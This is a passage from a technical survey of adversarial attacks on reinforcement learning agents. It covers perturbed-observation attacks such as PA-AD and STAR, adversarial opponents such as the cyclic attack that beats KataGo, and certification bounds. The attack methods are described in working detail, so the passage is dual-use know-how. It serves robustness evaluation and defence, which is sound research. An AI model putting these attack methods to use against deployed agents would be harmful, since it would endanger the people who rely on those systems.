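At each step, the director takes the true state as input and outputs a direction in policy space, which is a list of numbers, one per action, that sum to zero. The numbers are positive for actions that should become more likely and negative for the others. The actor then searches for the permitted observation that moves the agent's action distribution farthest in that direction. The agent acts on this observation, and the director's reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

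If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, the director picks an action and the actor tries to make that action's score exceed the others by as much as possible. If actions are continuous, the director picks a target action and the actor brings the agent's action as close to it as it can.

In an Atari game, the director chooses at most 18 numbers instead of 28,224. The actor computes gradients through the agent's network, so it needs no trial and error. Unlike SA-RL, this requires the attacker to know the network, which is only a minor problem for developers testing their own agent.

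PA-AD also starts training as a stronger attack than SA-RL, which begins by adding random noise. PA-AD's untrained director picks directions at random, but its actor still changes the policy a lot, so the attack initially behaves much like MaxDiff.

Sun and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that, for any MDP, fixed policy and budget, a director that solves its own problem optimally produces a worst-case attack. The proof relies on their earlier theorem that some worst-case policy lies on the outermost boundary of the perturbation set. The guarantee assumes a perfect actor and a fully trained director, but in practice the attacker has neither.

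For some agents, an actor that had to follow the director's chosen direction exactly would make the attack worse. In the softmax example from the section on the shape of the reachable set, the permitted action distributions form an arc that almost every direction from the base policy misses. Such an actor would nearly always leave the observation unchanged, and the director would learn nothing. For agents with stochastic policies, Sun and colleagues therefore let the actor maximise the size of the policy change plus λ times the cosine similarity between that change and the chosen direction. The actor may then be unable to produce some worst-case policies, whatever direction the director chooses.

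The results don't depend on careful tuning of λ. As λ varied from 0.2 to 5, the attacked agent's average score in Pong stayed between −20 and −18, and its reward in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, stayed between −2,597 and −2,239. However, all of these attacks could still fall short of the worst case.

The actor's search is approximate too. In most of the Atari experiments it takes a single gradient step, which changes the observation by the full budget even when leaving it unchanged would do the most harm. In the softmax example with x = 1, for instance, state 1 has a value of 0.667 under the true reading and 0.755 under a false reading at either limit.

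Sun and colleagues argue that in large environments these losses matter less than the director's difficulty in learning. Their experiments support this, since SA-RL has no separate actor and still did much worse on images.

### The results of 2022

Sun and colleagues published their final results in 2022. On Atari they attacked two standard kinds of agent: DQN, which learns action values and takes the highest, and A2C, which learns a policy and draws its actions from it. They trained SA-RL and PA-AD for equal numbers of frames, 5 million against DQN and 10 million against A2C, and averaged the scores over 1,000 episodes. These are some of the results for DQN:

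| Game | Budget per pixel | No attack | MinBest | MinQ | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |

PA-AD gave the lowest average score in all 13 combinations of game and agent, though not always by much. In Seaquest, the DQN agent averaged 2,304 points under PA-AD and 2,337 under a version of MinBest with a better optimiser. The ranking of the one-step attacks varies by game. MinBest is far stronger than MinQ in Pong but far weaker in RoadRunner. SA-RL was only slightly stronger than random noise.

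The budgets are small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so adjacent levels differ by about 0.004. The Pong budget is a twentieth of that. Rounding each pixel to the nearest level would erase the attack, so the attacker must be able to change the pixel values after the software has converted the image to the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who could only change what the camera sees would need a larger budget.

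Sun and colleagues compared a DQN agent for Pong with an image classifier of similar design to see why such a small budget is enough. With a budget of 0.005, they could make the agent choose a randomly selected wrong action every time, but they could force a chosen wrong label on the classifier in only 15% of attempts. They attribute the difference to the training objective. A classifier learns to score the right label well above the others, while DQN learns to estimate each action's value accurately, and these values can be close together. When they are, one wrong action reduces the return only slightly, and the damage comes from repeating such mistakes at every step.

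The other experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots learn to move. The agents had learned with PPO, a common training algorithm. The rewards are averages over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Numbers in the observation | No attack | MaxDiff | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
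| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The attack budgets were 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. PA-AD's largest lead over SA-RL was on Ant, which has by far the longest observation. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more damage. The difference was 304, which is not large given standard deviations of 218 for SA-RL and 307 for PA-AD. Still, it shows that an optimal formulation doesn't guarantee the strongest attack, since both methods have one and at least one of them did not reach the worst case.

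### When the worst case is known

In a few of these experiments, we can tell how close the attack came to the worst case because the environment has a minimum score. The minimum in Pong is −21, and PA-AD brought the DQN agent down to it, so −21 is the worst-case score for this agent and this budget. The same holds for the score of 0 in RoadRunner.

In MountainCar, an underpowered car must get up a hill. The agent observes only two numbers, and the lowest possible reward is −200. With the same amount of training, PA-AD reduced the agent's reward to −199.45, while SA-RL reduced it only to −128. Sun and colleagues attribute SA-RL's difficulty to the environment's rare rewards, which give a learner little feedback. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the two attacks converged to the same result. This suggests that both may be close to the worst case, but it is weaker evidence than the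 MountainCar result because both could have missed the same stronger attack.

Ant has no comparable floor. The best attack in the table before PA-AD implied that the worst-case reward was at most −872. PA-AD lowered this bound to −2,580 with the same agent and budget. The experiment doesn't show how much lower the worst-case reward could be. The total variation distance bound from the previous section doesn't help either, because the agent's actions in this test are continuous and deterministic.

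### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) present an attack called STAR in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. STAR uses a trained network to divide its perturbation budget among the sensor readings, and the gradient to set whether each reading goes up or down. They tested it on simulations of two four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, whose observations include joint angles and speeds.

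On Aliengo, STAR lowered the average reward per step from 0.941 to 0.622, a drop of 34%, compared with 28% for the best of the gradient attacks. On ANYmal the reward fell from 1.141 to 0.714, or 37%, compared with 31%. (The paper prints 45% and 38% for ANYmal, because it divides by Aliengo's unattacked reward.)

The comparison includes neither SA-RL nor PA-AD, so these figures don't show how STAR ranks among learned attacks. To make the attack less conspicuous, the formula always keeps the change to each reading below the permitted maximum, so STAR isn't a full search for the worst case either. The paper's two theorems about when an attack succeeds don't help explain the results, because they depend on the sum of the changes in the action probabilities, which is always zero.

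*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) studies an attacker who has never queried the agent's network and has only recordings of the task done safely, possibly from another controller. The attacker uses the recordings to build models of the policy and the safety limits, then searches these models for a harmful change at each step. The results concern how much an outsider could do, and an insider with the same budget could do at least as much.

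*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for violations of safety limits in teams of agents. One of its comparison attacks is designed to increase the predicted reward. This can make sense if an agent earns more reward by ignoring a safety limit, but then the measured reward is a poor indicator of the harm.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) give the most extensive recent comparison of attacks that seek the lowest reward within a fixed budget, in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They trained agents with six methods meant to make them robust, in three MuJoCo environments, and attacked each with 432 versions of Robust SARSA, 600 of SA-RL and 1,296 of PA-AD. Of the 18 combinations of method and environment, Robust SARSA gave the lowest reward in 10, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in only 1, despite having the most attempts. Many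 of the margins were small compared with the spread of the results.

PA-AD no longer leads on these robots, and neither does any other single attack. Robust SARSA does surprisingly well for an attack that doesn't plan beyond the action values of the unattacked agent, probably partly because it only has to learn to predict rewards, while the other two must learn a whole strategy. The observations in these environments also have few dimensions, so PA-AD benefits little from its smaller search space. The comparison doesn't include Ant or any game played from images, where PA-AD had its largest leads in 2022.

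The two studies also carry out PA-AD differently. Andam and colleagues report that the original experiments with continuous actions used the sum of two terms described above, although the PA-AD paper recommends aiming at a target action.

### How weak attacks make agents look robust

An agent can survive an attack because it is robust or because the attack is poor, and we can't tell which from the score alone. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) recounts that early defences proved inadequate once stronger attacks appeared. In one test by Sun and colleagues, a RoadRunner agent trained for robustness still scored 9,808 under the strongest of four one-step attacks. The PA-AD attack reduced this to 1,366 with the same budget of 3/255.

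How much a learned attack lowers the reward depends on its settings, such as the learning rate, as well as on the choice of attack. When Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for SA-RL on Walker, only one brought the reward below 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 the agent earned without an attack. About a fifth of the combinations they tried for PA-AD brought the reward below 2,000.

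Attack settings that work well against one agent rarely carry over to another. Andam and colleagues ran PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against agents from six training methods, and the most damaging 5% for each had little overlap. A developer who reuses the settings from an earlier paper may therefore test a new agent with a weak attack and overestimate the agent's robustness. Tuning the attack for each agent takes a lot of computing time, and the evaluation used about 8,300 processor-hours per environment.

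Relying on one type of attack is also risky. One Walker agent trained against PA-AD earned 5,781 without an attack. The best SA-RL attack reduced this to 4,701 and the best PA-AD attack to 3,737, but Robust SARSA reduced it to 1,624. Standard deviations between runs were more than 1,200, but a test with only the first two attacks would probably have made the agent look much more robust than it was.

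Averaging over many attacks can hide the worst case. In another experiment by Andam and colleagues, the agent with the best mean and median reward across 432 attacks failed almost completely under a few of them. The strongest attack gives the lowest upper bound on the worst-case reward, so it is the only one that matters here. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three researchers, therefore reports the lowest reward across all three types of attack.

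Even the lowest measured reward is an estimate. If thousands of attacks each have a noisy average, the lowest is partly due to bad luck for the agent and so overstates the attack's effect. Running that attack again on new episodes would correct for this. The choice of summary statistic can cause the opposite error. Andam and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. An attack that makes a robot fall in one episode out of five could substantially lower the expected reward but leave this figure almost unchanged.

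## How does an attack by an opposing player relate to perturbing a policy?

An opponent in a shared environment, such as the other player in a board game or another car on the road, chooses only its own actions. The agent sees the true state and responds as usual. The opponent can still do great damage, because it influences which states the agent faces and what the agent's actions lead to. We can analyse this as a change to the opponent's policy rather than the agent's.

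### The opponent's decision problem

In a two-player Markov game, the agent takes an action a and the opponent takes an action b. Both affect the agent's reward r(s,a,b) and the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a,b). If the agent's policy π is fixed, we can average over its actions to find what each action of the opponent leads to:

r̄(s,b) = Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a,b)

P̄(s′|s,b) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s,a,b)

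When the opponent follows a policy σ, the agent's value function satisfies

V^σ(s) = Σ_b σ(b|s) [ r̄(s,b) + γ Σ_s′ P̄(s′|s,b) V^σ(s′) ]

This is an ordinary Bellman equation with σ in place of the agent's policy. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) uses the same step to turn the game into an MDP that an attacker can solve with reinforcement learning. The value functions that opponents can produce therefore form a polytope, as they do for an unrestricted policy, and one deterministic opponent is the worst from every starting state. If the agent remembers earlier observations, an opponent who can't see that memory may do less damage than one who can.

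From the agent's side, we average over the opponent's actions instead. A change in the opponent's policy σ then alters the agent's rewards and transition probabilities but leaves π(·|s) the same in every state. An observation attack changes the agent's action distribution in the true state s but leaves the rewards and transition probabilities the same.

Game theory has a related measure, exploitability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define it as the best possible opponent's return against the agent minus the minimax value, the return that opponent would get against perfect play. Any successful attack gives a lower bound on exploitability and an upper bound on the agent's worst-case value.

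### Why a certificate for the agent's policy does not cover opponents

We can see the difference by adding an opponent and a third state, C, to the work-and-slip example. In A, the opponent can play normally, which changes nothing, or "lure". If it lures, the agent still receives a reward of 1 for working but moves to C whichever action it takes. In C, the agent can "escape" to A or "freeze" and stay in C, and neither action gives any reward. The opponent never lured during training, so the agent never learned what to do in C. We assume it always freezes there.

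Against the normal opponent, the value of A is 8.19, as before. If an adversary can change the agent's policy by a total variation distance of up to 0.1 in each of the three states, this value stays at or above 6.56 because the agent never reaches C. That certificate is valid, but an opponent who always lures reduces the value to 0.9 without changing the agent's action probabilities in any state.

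Part of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect agent would have a value of only 5.26 against the luring opponent. The agent's exploitability from A is therefore 5.26 − 0.9 = 4.36. If the agent always escaped from C but kept its policy in A and B, its value would be 4.74. Games from A against the normal opponent can't reveal this weakness, because even an unlimited change to the policy in C would leave the value of A at 8.19.

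### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in simulated robots that compete in pairs. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The attackers trained for only 20 million steps against a fixed victim and could observe its actions but not its network.

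In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

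| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | at most 1% |

The adversarial blocker evidently wins by influencing what the runner observes. Hiding the blocker changes the runner's policy from π(·|s) to π(·|h(s)), where h(s) is s with the blocker's position replaced by a fixed one. This change harms the runner against a normal blocker but helps it against the adversarial one, so we can't tell whether a policy change is harmful without knowing the opponent.

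To beat the runner, the attacker had to find particular positions that the runner responded badly to. Unfamiliar behaviour was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents. It did poorly when both wrestlers were four-legged. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions, 15 instead of 24, but a four-legged robot is probably also harder to knock over.

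Training the runners further against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, they found new blockers that won at least as often as the first. These blockers lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so they no longer relied on confusing it from a distance.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

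The robots were not especially skilled, and stronger agents might be harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them.

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a tree search that looks ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

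The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game and learn little, so it started against early versions of KataGo, then played stronger ones, and then ones that searched more.

The first adversary exploited a quirk in the scoring rules for computer Go. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped it completely.

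Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched program and found the "cyclic" attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often realises its mistake only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won the following shares of games against KataGo without the patch:

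| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Each amount of search makes KataGo a different agent with its own worst-case value. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, that value is at most about 0.03 with 4,096 visits and 0.28 with 10 million. By symmetry, a perfect player that played each colour equally often would win at least half its games. The last two rows have margins of error of more than 10 percentage points, so the exact benefit of searching ten times as much is uncertain. Using 10 million visits is also impractical because each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

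The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The underlying weakness is more widespread than these win rates suggest. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a collection of the game records, Pelrine beat a top-ranked bot on an online Go server in 14 of 15 games, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits.

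### Defences that stop the last attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits.

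In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the agent to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then tested each defended agent against newly trained adversaries.

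| Defended agent | Attack | Agent's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
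| Nine rounds of training | cyclic, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing.

Testing with a single attack can mislead, as the agent from the nine-round defence shows. The separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% as the agent searched more, so testing with that adversary alone would make 4,096 visits look nearly enough for safety. But the ninth-round adversary still won 42% of games when the agent used 16 times as many visits.

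The agent had learned to beat its earlier opponents, and usually won more than 95% of games against the latest one it had trained on. New variants of the same strategy still defeated it. Tseng and colleagues report that humans find these variants subtly different and about equally easy to defend against. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the agent to resist them, which limited how many the agent could learn from.

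The vision transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An agent that only plays itself may never encounter the positions it needs to correct its mistakes. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer designs significantly reduced the original cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44%, but Tseng and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable.

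Since these tests, KataGo's training site has listed strong new networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has also released a transformer-based network. The win rates above apply only to the older networks, because a new network is a new policy and needs a new attack. A better attack could win even more often against the older networks.

### Bystanders and dangerous positions

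An attacker can be a bystander rather than the agent's direct opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that share the victim's environment but take no part in its task. They report that this reduced the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, 80% in highway driving and 40% at an intersection.

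When every other agent is fixed, the bystanders also face a single decision problem, but they see only part of the state. They can't observe the victim's reward, so they are rewarded during training for damaging the victim or delaying its task. An attack that minimised the victim's actual reward could do more harm.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for settings in which an agent makes mistakes, instead of training an opponent to find them. This is faster than the KataGo attack, but a bad position lowers the agent's value from the normal start only if an opponent can bring that position about.

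### When the attacker only partly controls the opponent

None of these opponents had a budget. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, introduce one for an attacker who has hijacked another agent but has only partial control of it. Let σ̂ be that agent's normal policy. At each step it follows the attacker's policy σ̃ with probability ε and σ̂ otherwise, so its overall policy is

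σ(·|s) = (1 − ε) σ̂(·|s) + ε σ̃(·|s)

This is the mixture set of Tessler and colleagues, applied to the other agent's policy instead of the victim's. When ε = 1, the attacker fully controls the other agent's policy, as in the attacks on KataGo.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's value changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². The earlier bound of ε × spread/(1 − γ), applied to the opponent's policy, gives half of that, ε/(1 − γ)², because the spread of the opponent's action values is at most 1/(1 − γ).

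We can do better still by looking at when the attacker first takes control. Until then the game proceeds normally, and the attacker has not yet interfered by the time the agent receives the reward at step t with probability (1 − ε)^(t+1). Counting only the rewards before the first interference gives a certificate:

value under attack ≥ Σ_t γ^t (1 − ε)^(t+1) × (expected reward at step t in normal play)

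The right-hand side is the agent's normal value calculated with a discount factor of γ(1 − ε) and multiplied by 1 − ε. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how the agent behaves in unfamiliar states, because any reward after the first interference is counted as zero. Comparing it with the normal value shows that the loss is at most ε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))].

In the luring example, suppose the attacker controls the opponent with probability ε = 0.1 at each step. The attacker does best by luring whenever it can, which lowers the value of A from 8.19 to 4.52.

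| Method | Largest possible loss from A |
|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 3.67 |
| Certificate from normal play | 4.27 |
| ε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))] | 5.26 |
| ε × spread of the opponent's action values/(1 − γ) | 7.29 |
| ε/(1 − γ)² | 10 |
| Liu and colleagues' bound | 20 |

The agent can lose at most 8.19, so the last two bounds are uninformative here. The certificate guarantees a value of at least 3.92 even though the agent does nothing useful in C.

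Liu and colleagues also bound how visible the attack is. The sum of absolute differences between the distributions of visited states with and without the attack is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). This sum can't exceed 2 anyway, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is informative only for ε below about 0.11. In simulated wrestling, though, an attack with a limited budget changed the distribution much less than an unrestricted attack with the same win rate.

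### Training against a partly controlled opponent

The agent's best response is harder to find here than in the original mixture model, where the agent can simply take its best action. The attacker chooses its action to exploit the agent's policy, so the agent may have to randomise.

In rock-paper-scissors, if each player repeatedly switches to the best reply to the other's latest choice, they cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, and every policy along the way is easy to beat. Liu and colleagues instead find the attacker's full best reply, then change the agent's policy by only one small gradient step. In their test, this brought the agent close to an unexploitable policy, while four methods that updated both players at the same pace did not.

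Finding a full best reply in every round takes a lot of computation. In a second version of the algorithm, both players take gradient steps, but the attacker's steps are much larger, so that its policy stays close to a best reply.

For both versions, Liu and colleagues prove that the agent's worst-case value, averaged over the training rounds, comes within δ of the highest that any policy can achieve, after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/δ, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/(1 − γ). They give a rate of 1/δ² for the version with full best replies, but the proof uses a lemma that bounds the shortfall from the maximum by the square of a gradient's length. That bound fails for −z⁴, for example, whose shortfall near the maximum is z⁴ while the squared gradient is only about 16z⁶. If the lemma uses the length instead of its square, the same steps give 1/δ⁴, which is still polynomial.

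The guarantee assumes a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state, so it doesn't extend to neural networks. The bound on the number of rounds also depends on how often play under best replies visits each state compared with how often episodes start there. If best replies lead to a state where no episode starts, the bound is infinite. In the luring example, some episodes would therefore have to start in C. KataGo's developers did something similar by hand when they started games from cyclic positions.

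Liu and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game where a computer can find the exact best reply, and on RoboSumo, where many-legged robots wrestle. In poker, training with exact best replies gave the least exploitable agents, and the version with unequal gradient steps came close. In RoboSumo, they trained a new attacker against each finished agent. The table gives the attacker's score, counting a tie as half a win.

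| Budget the agent trained for | Attack with ε = 0.3 | Attack with ε = 0.7 | Attack with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

An agent does best when trained against the attack budget it will face, but overestimating that budget lowers its score only slightly. Against the weakest attack, an agent trained for full control scores only 0.06 lower than one trained for that attack, while an agent trained for ε = 0.3 does much worse against full control. These scores come from one attack algorithm, so a stronger attacker might do better, as happened in Go.

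### How much of this applies to KataGo?

With ε = 1, the certificate from normal play falls to 0, and the other general bounds are no smaller than the largest possible loss. Measuring the budget by total variation distance doesn't help. If an adversary always plays a move that a normal opponent would choose with probability p, the distance between their policies in that position is 1 − p, which is close to 1 for the strange moves that make up much of the cyclic attack.

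In a long game, the certificate guarantees little even if the attacker has only slight control of the opponent. Suppose the opponent makes at most 110 moves and the attacker controls each with probability ε = 0.01. In at least 33% of games the attacker never gets control, so the certificate guarantees KataGo only a third of its normal win rate. To guarantee 90% of that rate, ε must be no more than about 0.001. The cyclic attack needs many coordinated moves, so an attacker with this little control would probably do far less damage than the certificate allows.

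A limit on changes to the agent's observations doesn't suit this problem either. KataGo receives the correct board, and changing even one stone creates a different position that may call for a different move. Tseng and colleagues therefore define robustness by three other criteria: the agent should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, an attacker should need a lot of computing power to learn to beat it, and the agent should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

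A limit on the attacker's compute is realistic, but we don't know which policies an attacker could find within that limit, so we can't minimise the agent's value over them. Researchers can only measure how much compute a successful attack used. The separate adversary that beat the nine-round agent at 512 visits used less than 5% of the agent's training compute, and a more efficient search might need less.

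## Can bounds on a network's outputs certify the agent's reward?

A certificate must hold for every permitted attack. For observation attacks, the first step is to bound the outputs of the agent's network over every observation the attacker can produce within the budget. These bounds show which actions an attacker can cause, but not how much reward the agent would lose by taking them.

### Passing a range through a network

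Suppose the agent in the work-and-slip example has two sensors and two buttons, and the left button means work in A and recover in B. Its network has two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the sensor readings. The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU and is a standard part of neural networks. The left button's score is h₁ + 4.4h₂, and the right button's is h₁.

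In A, the true readings are 1 and 0.5, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.1. Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with the range of values it could take, one layer at a time.

| Quantity | Without an attack | Range under attack |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Score of left | 3.7 | 2.62 to 4.78 |
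| Score of right | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |

The lowest possible score for left, 2.62, is above the highest possible score for right, 1.7. If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, it presses left in A under every permitted attack, which makes left a certified action in A.

An action can be safe from attack even when the method fails to certify it. With a budget of 0.2, the lowest score of left is 1.54 and the highest score of right is 1.9, so the ranges overlap. But left always scores 4.4h₂ more than right, and h₂ is at least 0.1, so left wins by at least 0.44. The ranges overlap only because the method bounds each score separately, which lets h₁ be low in one score and high in the other.

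Methods such as Fast-Lin and CROWN give tighter bounds by bounding each output with linear functions of the inputs. A ReLU is linear if its input is always positive or always negative. If its input can have either sign, these methods enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. For an input between −0.1 and 1.1, Fast-Lin's lower line allows an output of −0.09, although the true output is never negative. With larger budgets, more ReLUs have inputs that can take either sign, so the bounds become looser.

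Exact methods avoid this looseness, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*).

### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses these bounds while the agent is running. Its method, CARRL, assumes the true state is within the budget of the observed state. For each action, it calculates a lower bound on the network's action value over all those possible states, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound.

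Suppose an agent can drive fast, with an action value between 1 and 9 depending on the true state, or slowly, with a value between 5 and 7. An ordinary agent may drive fast if the observation looks favourable. CARRL drives slowly because the worst-case value is 5 rather than 1. It also certifies that driving slowly is at most 4 worse than the best action for the true state, since that action is worth at most 9.

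This certificate covers one decision and treats the network's action values as correct. If they were the optimal values, the performance-difference identity would extend the certificate to all future decisions. If the chosen action's value were always within g of the best action's, the agent would lose at most g/(1 − γ) compared with optimal play. If the network's values were wrong by up to η, that gap could be as large as g + 2η, and nobody knows η for a typical deep network. Even with perfect values, a gap of 4 and γ = 0.9 would allow a loss of 40, so the bound is uninformative here.

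Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on three tasks. In cartpole, with a network of two four-unit layers, an attack of size 0.075 reduced the reward from 200 to 105. CARRL restored it to 200 when set to defend against attacks of size up to 0.1. An earlier version, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), raised the reward under random noise from 141 to 180.

In the second task, a vehicle had to avoid a pedestrian whose position the attacker could misreport. The network had two 64-unit layers. With an assumed attack budget of up to about 0.1, the vehicle had fewer collisions and earned more reward. Above about 0.2, the reward fell sharply, and the vehicle became so cautious that it sometimes never reached its goal. The bounds were also loose for large budgets. In one example, the lowest action value found by sampling was 0.30, while the certified lower bound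 was 0.16.

The third task was Pong, where the attacker could shift the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. Here CARRL runs the network once for each position the ball could really be in and takes the lowest value for each action, instead of propagating bounds. This is exact for that attack but covers no other changes to the image. *CROP* (2021) describes CARRL as suitable only for low-dimensional environments.

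In the first two tasks, the attack was a single gradient step towards the action that the ordinary agent valued least. A stronger attack, designed for CARRL's way of choosing actions, might do more damage.

### How many actions can be certified?

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced RADIAL-RL in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. The method uses interval bounds during training to keep the scores of good and bad actions apart. The researchers measured the share of decisions with a certified action in four Atari games, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255. This share was zero in every game for an ordinary DQN agent. The table compares RADIAL with an earlier robust agent by Zhang and colleagues, and gives each agent's reward under a gradient attack with the same limit.

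| Game | Zhang and colleagues: certified actions | Reward under attack | RADIAL: certified actions | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 97.6% | 1,237 | 98.1% | 1,350 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 99.8% | 33.4 |
| Pong | 100% | 21 | 89.4% | 21 |
| RoadRunner | 60.2% | 44,300 | 99.4% | 44,445 |

If every action in an episode is certified, so is the episode's reward. The attacker can't change the first action, so the agent reaches the same next state as it would without an attack, and the same holds at every later step. This argument doesn't require knowing the environment's rules.

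The argument fails if even one action is uncertified. If 99.4% of actions are certified, an episode of 1,000 decisions has about six uncertified ones. Changing one of them can take the agent to states it didn't visit in the test, where the certified rate may be much lower. The share of certified actions therefore doesn't translate directly into a share of the reward.

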